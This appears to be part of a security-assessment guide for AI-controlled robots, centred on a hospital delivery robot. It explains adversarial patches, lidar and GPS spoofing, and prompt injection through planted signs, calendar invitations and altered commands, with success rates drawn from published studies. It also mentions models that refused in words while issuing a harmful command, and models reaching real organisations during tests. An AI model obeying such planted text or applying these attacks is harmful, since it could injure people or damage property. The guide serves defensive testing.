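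Tests on real hardware have needed more human help. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt a known attack on one PLC model to another (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*). The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) notes that the work required significant human guidance and destroyed hardware by accident. The accident may be the more important result for an assessor, because someone who intends only to explore a controller they don't fully understand can still break it.

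Defenders can use the same tools. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States used Claude to emulate attacks on a simulated water treatment plant in far less time than it would otherwise have taken.

### Choosing an attacker profile

An attacker profile is a written statement of what the assessor assumes an attacker knows, owns and can reach. IEC 62443, a widely used series of standards for industrial security, has four security levels based on the kind of attacker a system should withstand. Level 2 assumes a deliberate attacker with simple means and general skills, while level 3 assumes one with sophisticated means and skills specific to industrial control. A person with general skills can now get much of that specific skill from an AI model, so assessors can no longer safely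 choose level 2 just because few people understand the equipment.

A better starting point is to assume that every attacker has the knowledge in public manuals, published research and lists of known flaws, along with a model that can turn it into working code. The assessor can then ask what the attacker would still lack, such as how a particular plant's valves are wired, what limits its engineers have set or when its staff go home. A model can't supply these details unless someone gives it that information. This makes stolen project files more dangerous than they used to be, since a model can help an outsider understand them.

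Three profiles cover most assessments:

| Attacker | Assume they have | What still limits them | When to plan for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with an AI model | Published engineering knowledge and scripts for known flaws | No knowledge of this site's layout and settings | Always |
| Insider or former contractor | Knowledge of the site, possibly old logins, and AI help with the hacking | Little time or money, and a higher risk of being identified | When staff or contractors can reach the controls |
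| State-backed group | Months inside the network and similar equipment to practise on | Needs a reason to choose this target | When failure could endanger many people or cut off an essential service |

The last attacker profile does not depend on AI. *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, a Help Net Security article on Dragos's annual review, describes several state-aligned groups that spent 2025 mapping control loops and collecting configuration and alarm files that would help them interfere with physical processes.

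The first profile also covers attacks that no person ordered. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models reached real organisations during security tests. According to onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*, the models used weak passwords and other simple openings, the same weaknesses an outsider would try first.

For the hospital's delivery robot, the assessor should plan for both the outsider and the insider. The outsider can buy the same robot, have a model explain its manual, and practise on it for weeks. An outsider can't buy the hospital's maps, door permissions and delivery logs, but one who steals them gains much of the insider's advantage. A state-backed group is less likely to choose this robot, but if such a group might target the hospital for other reasons, the hospital should not rely only on keeping attackers out. It should also limit what a compromised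 robot can physically do.

Under any of these profiles, the assessor can no longer dismiss an attack just because it would take a control engineer. The assessor should name the specific item the attacker would lack, such as a physical key or an unpublished setting, and check that the attacker couldn't get it.

An attacker profile also goes out of date. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the best open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. One full attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far.

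Mythos Preview dates from April 2026, so the same delay would have made an equally capable model available to anyone between August and November. AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not match such a large jump on schedule, and a joint UK–US test in July found that Kimi K3, one of the newest open-weight models, still trailed the leading US closed models. The delay can be as short as four months, so a yearly review is too slow. The assessor should date the profile and review it at least every four months, or sooner if a model completes an industrial test that earlier models failed.

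## Testing whether the sensors can be deceived

An outsider with no password or network access can stand in a corridor and change what the delivery robot's sensors pick up. The error then passes through the rest of the control loop. If the vision model fails to detect a person, the planner may send the robot through the spot where the person is standing, and the motors carry out a valid command. The access logs look normal because nobody has broken into the system.

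A false sensor reading does not always affect how a car drives. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces how false returns to a car's lidar, its laser distance sensor, lead to a false detection, a planning error and then braking. This sequence depends on the car's software giving lidar more weight than its other sensors.

### Why tiny changes can flip a decision

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often in a way people overlook, so that a model produces the wrong output. How this works is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input value, such as a pixel's brightness, by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose the model reports a person whenever the score is above zero.

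With inputs *x* and weights *w*, the score is *w·x*. If an attacker adds a change *η* to the inputs, the score becomes *w·x* + *w·η*. Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most *ε*. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker reduces every input with a positive weight by *ε* and raises every input with a negative weight by *ε*. Each of these changes lowers the score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that together they lower it by *ε* × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of the weights and *n* is the number of inputs.

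With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and changes of 0.01 to each input, the score falls by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1. A person who scored 0.8 now scores −0.2, and the model no longer detects them. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000 ≈ 0.03. A model that works well despite dust and camera noise can still fail against a calculated pattern.

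A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient, which measures how the model's error responds to a slight change in each input. They tested this on handwritten digits, changing each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, which left the digits readable to people. The error rate of a linear model that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, and a neural network misread 89.4% of the altered digits.

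They argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents evidence against this, reporting that networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The calculation above shows how tiny changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

### From a picture file to a printed sticker

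A pattern calculated for a single picture tends to stop working when the camera moves, because each pixel then captures a different part of the pattern. Attackers get around this with expectation over transformation, a method in which software simulates the pattern at many angles, distances and light levels and adjusts it to improve its average effect on the model.

Suppose a pattern must shift the score by at least 1 to cause a misreading. A pattern that shifts it by 3 when viewed from straight ahead, but by nothing from four other positions, has an average effect of 0.6 and causes a misreading from only one position. A pattern that shifts the score by 1.2 from each of the five positions has a higher average effect, 1.2, and causes a misreading from all of them.

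In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on road signs and made a classifier misread them under various physical conditions, according to Vassilev and colleagues. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2020 researchers subtly altered a speed-limit sign and made Tesla cars speed up by 50 miles per hour. Such results suggested that anyone with a printer could endanger traffic, but most published attacks had been tried only on academic models.

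### Commercial cars resisted most sign attacks

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from popular brands. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from an AI model, including the 2018 sticker method. Because the cars' software is secret, they calculated the attack patterns on two publicly available AI models and hoped they would also work on the cars. They then drove towards stop signs and 25 mph signs at 5 mph, on a rooftop car park in bright sunshine, and checked whether the car displayed the sign when it should.

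Of the 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign detection, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for patterns transferred to an unfamiliar model.

Wang and colleagues think a major reason may be that cars keep detected signs in memory. Three of the four cars needed to detect a sign for only one second, and still responded to it a minute after the researchers hid it. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must therefore work at every moment of the approach, while a fake sign has to work only once. If an attack works with probability *x* at each of *m* independent moments, hiding succeeds with probability *x*ᵐ and a fake sign with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ. For *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, these probabilities are about 3%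 and 97%. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory in this way, the success rate of the 2018 method fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even for an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because every attack failed against the one car that did not remember signs, and the two successes were against a car that did. The tests on real cars covered only attacks that hide signs, so they provide no evidence that commercial cars resist fake ones. A car with a memory should be easier to fool with a fake sign than by hiding a real one.

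### Drones and small robots did worse

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), presented at NDSS in 2026, tested an attack on complete drones that follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around the person in its camera picture and flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. A pattern printed on an umbrella made the tracking model shrink the box to a small part of the umbrella. A smaller box normally means that the person has moved away, so the drone flew closer.

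The researchers flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing how the drones' software worked. The DJI Neo came within half a metre, which the study counts as a crash, in 60% of flights, and the HoverAir did so in 80%. The larger DJI Mini 4 Pro never came that close, but in 60% of flights it came within nine metres, the range of a net gun. The two smaller drones started about two metres away and the Mini started 12 metres away, so better software may not be the only reason for the difference. The study also reports a 100% success rate against AI models that the researchers knew fully, but in that test a person carried the drone along the ground.

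Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and its pattern had averaged just 18.2% in recorded-video tests against models it was not designed for. A laboratory score can therefore understate the danger as well as overstate it. The video score counted frames at many levels of strictness, but if each misreading brings a drone a little closer, the attack can succeed without fooling it in every frame.

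*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tested small robot cars that steer by camera at 1 to 2 metres per second, about the delivery robot's speed. False lane lines projected onto the floor made the cars steer well away from their normal path. The cars' processing load and frame rate stayed close to normal, so a monitor that checks only for an overloaded computer would not detect this attack. The cars had one camera and no defences, which makes them an easier target than a commercial product.

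### False lidar returns

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. Light takes about 67 nanoseconds to travel to a wall 10 metres away and back. If a pulse from an attacker's laser arrives 33 nanoseconds before the true reflection, the wall appears to be 5 metres away. An attacker can also hide an object by sending so many pulses that the lidar can't detect the true reflections.

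In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, another NDSS 2025 study, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues aimed lasers from the roadside at a car approaching at 60 km/h, starting when it was as far as 110 metres away. The attack hid a pedestrian in at least 96% of measurements until the car was 20 metres away, which is its braking distance at that speed. No driving software controlled the car, so the test shows a detection failure but not a collision.

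A separate test did include driving software, but at lower speeds. Without an attack, the test vehicle stopped seven metres before an inflatable mock car. Under attack, it hit the mock car at up to 5 km/h. A ghost wall made the vehicle stop from 15 km/h and stay stopped while the attack lasted. These speeds are too low to show much about motorway driving, but 5 km/h is about 1.4 metres per second, close to the delivery robot's top speed.

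Newer lidars make such attacks harder. Some vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats the method used to create the ghost wall. Some give their pulses a recognisable pattern and reject pulses that lack it. Sato and colleagues designed an attack that often gets past the pattern check, but it needs more elaborate equipment.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how flat mirrors, without any electronics, can create phantom obstacles or conceal real ones from lidar. The study measured the reflections in real experiments and simulated their effects on driving. A hospital has mirrors and glass doors, so the delivery robot needs testing with reflective surfaces even if nobody intends to attack it.

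False lidar returns can also mislead a robot about where it is. Many robots find their position by matching each scan against a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that false returns caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres in three popular matching algorithms, in experiments with ground vehicles. That is more than the width of a typical traffic lane, and in a hospital it could put the robot at the wrong door or near a staircase. Distinctive surroundings used to offer some protection, because they give the software more to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an improved attack that succeeds more often in such places, including indoors.

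### False satellite positions

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals. Most civilian signals carry no proof of where they came from, so a nearby transmitter can mislead the receiver by sending stronger copies with altered timing. A radio signal travels 3 metres in 10 nanoseconds, so very small timing changes can move the calculated position.

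In 2013, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to steer a 65-metre yacht off course in the Mediterranean, in a test agreed with its crew. They shifted the false position gradually, and the crew corrected for a drift that did not exist. Each correction took the yacht further from its route while the chart showed a straight line. A drone or an outdoor delivery robot would need a test with false GPS signals, but the hospital robot's assessor can leave it out because the robot works indoors from a built-in map.

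### Do real attackers calculate gradients?

An assessor could reasonably object that criminals don't work this way. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial system that detects phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages the system had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images, not optimisation. People who tried to fool the identity service ID.me in 2020 wore masks or held up pictures and videos of other people.

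In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States argue that an ordinary cyberattack on an AI system is often more practical than a mathematical attack on its model if the attacker already has access to the computers.

The phishing case is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that calculated ones are rare, because the researchers looked only at pages the system was unsure about. A well-calculated example would make the system confidently wrong, so the researchers would not have seen it. Smith and Ingram's condition also matters for the robot, since a visitor in the corridor has no access to its computers. Not every attacker has to do the mathematics, since one person can calculate a pattern and others can print it.

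In the umbrella study, printing a photo of the tracked person on the umbrella scored 36.0% on recorded video, compared with 53.6% for the best calculated pattern. When both the person and the place were new, the photo fell to 12.6% and the calculated pattern to 34.0%. Assessors should therefore try simple tricks first, because they take little effort and sometimes work. If the robot passes, the assessor still needs to try calculated patterns.

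### A test procedure

The assessor should list the misreadings that could injure someone and test those first, since a model can make thousands of errors that don't matter. For the delivery robot, overlooking a person is more dangerous than mistaking a trolley for a bed. The next section covers a different problem, written signs that the planner obeys as instructions.

The test should use the whole robot, with its normal sensors, software and brakes. Testing the vision model alone can help find patterns that might deceive it, but doesn't show how the rest of the machine responds to a misreading. A car's memory may correct the error, while a drone's movement may make it worse. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving software, also argues for closed-loop tests, in which each movement changes what the camera captures next.

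The assessor should then vary the distance, angle, light and speed. Wang and colleagues kept their light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux, which makes their runs comparable, but their results don't cover dusk or rain. A hospital corridor may be much darker at night than at noon.

Each condition also needs a run without the attack, to show how often the detector fails on its own. When Sato and colleagues tested one of the newer lidars with the car at 60 km/h and 20 to 30 metres from the pedestrian, their attack succeeded 50% of the time. But the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that distance without any attack, so the attack made no measurable difference there.

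The number of runs matters too. An attack that fails in all three runs could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level, because the chance of three failures would then be 0.37³, or about 5%. After 30 failures in a row, the upper limit falls to about 10%.

Finally, the assessor should record what the robot did as well as how often the model was wrong. *Off the Rails* (2026), which tested driving planners on recorded journeys, shows how far the two can differ. On one journey, a calculated patch raised the collision rate of two planners from 16.7% to 33.3%. A patch with a random texture had a 100% "attack success rate" against another planner but did not change its collision rate.

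The table applies this to the delivery robot. The tests should use a dummy in place of a person, in a closed corridor, with someone ready to press the emergency stop.

| Dangerous misreading | Try first | Then try | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot overlooks a person | Partly hidden bodies, unusual clothing, glare | A printed pattern calculated on a similar model | Closest distance to the dummy, and speed at any contact |
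| The robot detects an obstacle that isn't there | Posters, mirrors, shadows | Projected shapes, false lidar returns | How sharply it brakes, and how long it blocks the corridor |
| The robot misjudges its position | Mirrors, moved furniture | False lidar returns, with a specialist laboratory | Distance from the planned route, and from any stairs |

### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training adds altered examples, with the correct labels, to the training data. In Goodfellow and colleagues' digit test, it cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the model was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Vassilev and colleagues warn that the method makes training more expensive and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. A robot that is harder to fool with stickers but overlooks more people on a normal day could be more dangerous overall.

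Randomised smoothing, a certified defence, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the model's most common answer. Cohen and colleagues developed a version that guarantees the result will withstand small enough changes to the picture. With two possible answers, if a share *p* of the noisy copies agree, no change shorter than *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the result. *σ* is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value.

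For *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the guarantee covers changes up to a length of 0.32. The earlier attack changed 1,000 inputs by 0.01 each, which gives a length of 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.316, so the attack narrowly fails. But a sticker that changes only 100 inputs by 0.5 each produces a change of length 5, far beyond the guarantee. The noise also reduces accuracy, and the voting takes time. If the robot needs 10 milliseconds per copy and processes 100 copies one after another, it travels 1.5 metres at full speed before it has an answer.

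Formal verification proves mathematically that no input change within a stated range can alter a model's output. It offers the strongest assurance of these methods, but Vassilev and colleagues note that it takes a lot of computing, scales poorly to large networks and supports only some types of calculation. The proof also covers only the stated range, and it is harder to define a range that includes any sticker a visitor might bring than one in which any pixel may change by 0.01.

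Cross-checks compare one source of information with another. Nagata and colleagues detected false lidar positions by comparing them with data from inertial sensors, which track the robot's movement and are unaffected by a laser aimed at the lidar. Many robots already have inertial sensors, so this check may need no new hardware. Adding cameras or radar costs more, and Sato and colleagues caution that these have weaknesses of their own and may create new ways to attack the robot. Extra sensors also help little if the software always uses the lidar data when readings conflict.

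A check can fail against an attacker who knows about it. Xie and colleagues tested their umbrella against a defence that checks whether the tracked box moves as a person would. The defence detected the basic pattern in 60.7% of cases, but only 2.8% after they redesigned the pattern to keep the movement plausible. Another defence raised the alarm for an ordinary umbrella 66.3% of the time, more often than for the redesigned attack, so its alarms would be of little use when people are carrying umbrellas.

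The robot also needs a rule for what to do when its sensors give conflicting readings. Sato and colleagues suggest that even slowing down may reduce the harm. A speed limit that applies regardless of the sensor readings, covered in a later section, would protect people when no alarm sounds. However, anyone who can trigger the rule for conflicting readings can delay a delivery, so the hospital needs staff who can fetch urgent medicines by hand.

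## Testing whether outside text can take over a machine

A sign can be dangerous even when a robot's cameras and vision model work perfectly, because a language model may follow the words on it. In prompt injection, someone places text or images where a model will read them, to make the model treat them as instructions. The flyer that made a robot dog raise its fists appears to have worked this way.

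### Why a model can't reliably tell instructions from other text

A language model receives its owner's rules, the user's request and any text from cameras, messages or websites as a single sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts which tokens should come next. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the owner's rules priority, but training only makes this more likely, and nothing in the design stops the rest of the text from affecting the output. A database, by contrast, can store a command that someone types into the "name" field without running it. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) identifies this inability to separate data reliably from instructions as the weakness behind prompt injection.

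In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) planted an order in a simulated kitchen robot's input, telling it to break a mug and an egg. The robot carried out 20% of the breakages when a plain order appeared among its observations and 50% when the same order appeared in its task instructions. With three more persuasive wordings, it carried out 50% to 70%, and the order's position made little difference. Each figure comes from five runs with GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, so the exact rates mean little. But the results suggest that a model can partly distinguish observations from instructions, and that careful wording can make it treat them alike.

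In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who talks the model out of its own rules. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the text and the user is a victim. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) points out that planted text on a wall can look just like a safety notice or a sticky note. After a jailbreak, investigators can find the attacker's own request in the robot's logs, but after an injection the logs may show only a nurse asking for an ordinary delivery. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may not protect it against a notice that gives a new delivery address, because nothing in the notice is obviously harmful.

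### From a notice on the wall to a movement

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) divides an LLM-controlled robot into a planner, software that translates the plan into commands, the hardware that carries them out, and a feedback loop. Suppose a nurse asks the delivery robot to take insulin to ward 6, and the planner receives the camera pictures along with the request. A visitor has taped up a notice saying that deliveries for ward 6 now go to a landing at the top of a back staircase.

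1. **Text read:** the camera captures the notice, and its words join the nurse's request in the planner's input.
2. **Plan changed:** the planner replaces "drive to ward 6" with "drive to the landing".
3. **Command issued:** the translation software turns this step into a valid drive command with the landing's position on the map.
4. **Movement made:** the motors take 100 kg of robot towards the stairs, and the next picture goes back to the planner.

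A monitor that looks for faults won't detect the problem, because no component has malfunctioned. The feedback loop may correct the error once the notice is out of view. With one of the wordings in the kitchen simulation, the robot returned to its proper task after every diversion, but later correction doesn't help if the diversion makes a robot fall down the stairs.

Harmful output is also harder to recognise when it controls physical movement. Huang and colleagues note that a command to move forward may be safe in open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person, so a filter that looks for dangerous words can miss it. Checking the model's reply is not enough either, because Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *BadRobot* that models sometimes refused a harmful request in words while issuing the command to carry it out.

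To carry out a harmful plan, a robot needs one that uses functions that exist in its software, names places it can reach and puts the steps in a workable order. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack designed for chatbots that succeeded in only 5 of 35 attempts on a wheeled robot, because the resulting plans misused the robot's functions. A version adapted to those functions succeeded all 35 times. Longer plans are also harder to plant. In the kitchen simulation, text among the observations achieved an average of 63% of the two breakages but only 15% of the four-step goal of shutting a knife in a microwave.

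This gives limited protection, because the planner can work out the details for the attacker. Nagaraja and colleagues found that once the model attempted a harmful action, the simulator almost always completed it. Some functions are also dangerous in themselves. The language model in the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, could switch off obstacle avoidance, and Robey and colleagues found that the dog would then walk into anything in its path.

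### The first attacks on real robots

In 2024 Robey and colleagues requested seven harmful actions from each of three systems, five times each. One system, NVIDIA's Dolphins driving model, only wrote plans and did not move a car. It produced a dangerous plan in 5 of 35 attempts with direct requests and in all 35 with a jailbreak. For the Go2 robot dog, the researchers counted only harmful actions that it physically carried out, which happened in 3 of 35 attempts with direct requests and in all 35 with the jailbreak.

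Some of these actions were harmful only in name. For example, "delivering a bomb" meant walking forward a metre and sitting down. The Go2 result shows that a user could get past the model's refusals and make the dog move, but not how badly the dog could have hurt someone.

Zhang and colleagues gave two robot arms spoken requests. The arms carried out 68.57% of harmful requests under attack and 22.85% when the researchers simply asked. Because plain requests sometimes worked, it makes sense to start any test with them. In both studies the attacker was the user, and the language models were early models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Robey and colleagues informed NVIDIA, Unitree and Clearpath, which makes the wheeled robot, before publishing. Zhang and colleagues also informed the makers and developers concerned, and said some safeguards might follow.

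### Written signs that redirect drones and vehicles

In later studies, the attacker used only a printed sign. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used software to search for the words and colours that worked best on a model. In one simulation, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, one clear and one with debris. Without a sign, it always chose the clear roof. When the roof with debris had a sign stating that it was safe to land there, the drone landed on that roof in 92% of runs.

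Another test used a small robot car with another vehicle blocking its way. GPT-4o commanded the car to proceed in about 88% of cases with a sign on the other vehicle and 93% with a sign beside it, compared with 4% without a sign. These rates appear to count the model's commands in response to photographs, not collisions. In one case the model's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a crash, but still recommended it because of the sign. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked on a driving model, so people nearby may not understand a sign that the model follows.

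In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) got lower rates with notes that they had not adjusted to each model. They placed 20 different notes, one at a time, on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables, and scored only the models' plans. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the notes in 29.4% of trials, GPT-4o in 27.0% and Qwen3-VL-32B in only 5.0%. A note wishing the reader a nice day never changed the plan in the attacker's favour.

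Success rates varied widely between notes, which the averages don't show. Ordinary-looking labels never worked, while notes written as if they came from an operator, the system or a safety authority worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the original command. An attacker needs only one note that works, so a tester should report the success rate of the most successful note as well as the average.

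The study also separates two reasons why an attack can fail. The model may not mention the note in its reasoning at all, or it may mention the note and decide against following it. The success rate is therefore approximately

*P*(success) = *P*(mentions the note) × *P*(follows it, once mentioned).

For GPT-4o this is 0.351 × 0.767 ≈ 0.27, and for Qwen3-VL it is 0.242 × 0.207 ≈ 0.05. Qwen3-VL did well partly because it overlooked notes, which a hospital robot can't do if it has to read signs. If Qwen3-VL had mentioned every note and still followed the same share of those it mentioned, its rate would have been about 21%.

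### Calendar invitations that opened windows

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistant, which people were already using. They put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation and sent it to their own test accounts. Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming events. Later in the same conversation, it opened the windows in an apartment, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights. The attack required only the victim's email address and calendar settings that let the invitation through. Other attacks in the study stole data.

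Google had designed the assistant so that the part that reads the calendar could not start the part that controls the home. But the calendar part sent its output, including the planted instructions, to a coordinating model that could start either one. The study reports demonstrations, not success rates over repeated trials, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how reliably it worked.

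The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. By June, Google had added more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google's statement called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the techniques working on real devices. Nassi and colleagues used a scoring scheme to estimate that a full set of defences would lower the risk of the window attack from critical to medium, but they did not repeat the attacks against those defences.

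### Models that turn instructions directly into movements

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and written instructions directly into robot movements, often without a written plan that a person or a second program could check first.

In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) changed an average of about three characters per command, so that each command looked like it contained a typing error. In one example, a misspelling of "stove" made the robot put a bowl on a plate instead. In simulated cases where the robot could normally do both the intended task and the attacker's, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven of nine models, and 83% of the time on the most resistant one. Similar changes redirected a real robot arm. The attacker has to be able to alter the command and try out many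 versions beforehand, so the attack is more practical for someone with access to the robot's task queue than for a visitor who can only show the robot a sign.

A visitor could use an image that contains no readable order. Such images work like the calculated patterns in the previous section, but they act directly on the model that chooses the machine's movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), an 18 cm printed patch cut a real robot arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), a specially designed object reduced another real robot's success at grabbing a roller from 76% to 36%. The object still had an effect when it was visible to only one of the robot's cameras.

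These figures measure failed tasks, and a failed task is not necessarily dangerous. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) comes closer to showing control. Whenever the researchers put a printed patch in view, a real arm moved to a position they had chosen and stayed there, and it resumed its task when they removed the patch. In simulation, a patch without the calculated pattern also made 39.5% of tasks fail, so every test needs a control run with such a patch. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used images to make models stop acting and ignore later instructions, with an average success rate of 76.2%. Freezing is less safe when a robot is blocking a fire exit than when an arm is holding nothing.

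Attacks often weaken outside simulation. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports that an attack on a model in use succeeded in 42.5% of trials on a real robot arm, below its rate in simulation. Fixing the weakness may take longer than it took Google, which could update Gemini for everyone. Many vision-language-action models have publicly available weights, and their makers cannot change copies that robot builders have already downloaded.

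### A test procedure

The assessor should first list every source of text that reaches the model. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) lists typed text, text in camera images, transcribed speech, web pages, the robot's memory and messages from other AI agents. The assessor should then list every action the model can trigger, including changes to settings. For the delivery robot, these might be driving to a place, setting the speed, unlocking the medicine drawer, opening a door, calling a lift and stopping.

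| What the planner reads | Who can write it | Combination to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Signs and labels in view | Any visitor | Sign sends the robot to the top of a staircase |
| Speech near the robot | Anyone within earshot | Voice makes it move off while someone is loading it |
| Delivery requests and notes | Staff, or anyone with a staff login | Note unlocks the drawer in a public corridor |
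| Memory of earlier jobs | Anyone who planted text earlier | Yesterday's false route returns today |
| Messages from other robots and lifts | Anyone who controls the sender | Message sends it through a lift door with no lift behind it |

Five sources and six actions make 30 combinations, and testing each one 30 times takes 900 runs. That is too many for a hospital corridor but practical in simulation, where nobody can get hurt. The wording also needs to vary. In Burbano and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o on the landing task, signs worked 25.5% of the time in plain colours and 72.75% of the time when software had also chosen the colours, so one handwritten sign that fails shows very little.

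For each combination, the assessor should count separately how often the planted instruction appeared in the plan, how often the software issued the command, how often the robot began to move, and how often it completed the dangerous action. Suppose 100 notices lead to 40 bad plans, 12 commands and 3 dangerous movements. The 3 movements are the best measure of the present danger, but if an update weakens whatever stopped the other 9 commands, dangerous movements could quadruple to 12.

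A test needs to check what else the robot did, as well as whether the delivery arrived. In 10 of 80 single-robot runs, Nagaraja and colleagues' robot finished its real task and also achieved the attacker's goal, so a supervisor who looked only at completed tasks would have noticed nothing. Hospitals that run several robots from one planner also need to test whether text planted in one robot's observations affects the others. When the researchers planted text in only the first robot's observations, the second robot took part in the breakages in all five runs. When they planted it only in the second robot's observations, the first robot never took part, because the model chose the first robot's action before it reached the planted text.

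An attack that rarely succeeds can still be a high risk if it is repeated often. If a sign works 5% of the time and the robot passes it 40 times a day, the chance that it works at least once that day is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, provided the attempts are independent. They may not be, since a model often produces the same output for the same image, but light, viewing angle and the delivery request will vary during the day, which makes the attempts less alike.

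The most dangerous combinations then need a test on the real robot, with the same precautions as the sensor tests, because simulators have errors. The simulator in the kitchen study let the robot slice an egg it had already smashed, so the attack appeared to disrupt the robot's assigned task less than it would have in a real kitchen.

### Where each defence fails

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three simple defences against their notes. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded.

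| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Asking the model to check the plan separately | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering all text in the picture | 0% | 0% | 0% |

**Filters** remove or block suspicious input. The strictest kind covers the text, and it stopped every attack. However, the researchers used clearly printed notes in a fixed place, which software can easily find. A delivery robot that can't see text also can't check a medicine label or obey a sign about a closed corridor. Another filter replaces each command with the closest one on a list of approved tasks. In Puthumanaillam and colleagues' tests on one model, this cut the success rate of altered commands from 95.1% to 7.4%, compared with 31.8% for spelling correction alone, and kept 94.2% of the robot's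 normal performance. The list doesn't help if the attacker wants an approved task done at the wrong time or place.

**Training** can make a model refuse more often, but the improvement may not carry over to other attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested a model with extra training on the effects of physical actions. One attack's success rate fell from 60% to 49%, while two others rose, from 40% to 46% and from 36% to 38%. The rises are small and could be due to chance, but these results give no reason to expect the training to protect against attacks in general.

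**Separating trusted from untrusted input** addresses the cause of the problem, though some information usually has to pass from one side to the other. Google's separation failed because the calendar's output reached the coordinating model as free text. Nagaraja and colleagues gave each robot its own call to the language model, which reduced the spread between robots but did not end it, because the robots still shared a memory and a task list. For the delivery robot, a separate program could read door signs and pass on only a ward number from a fixed list. A false sign could still send the robot to the wrong ward but could not give it a new kind of order.

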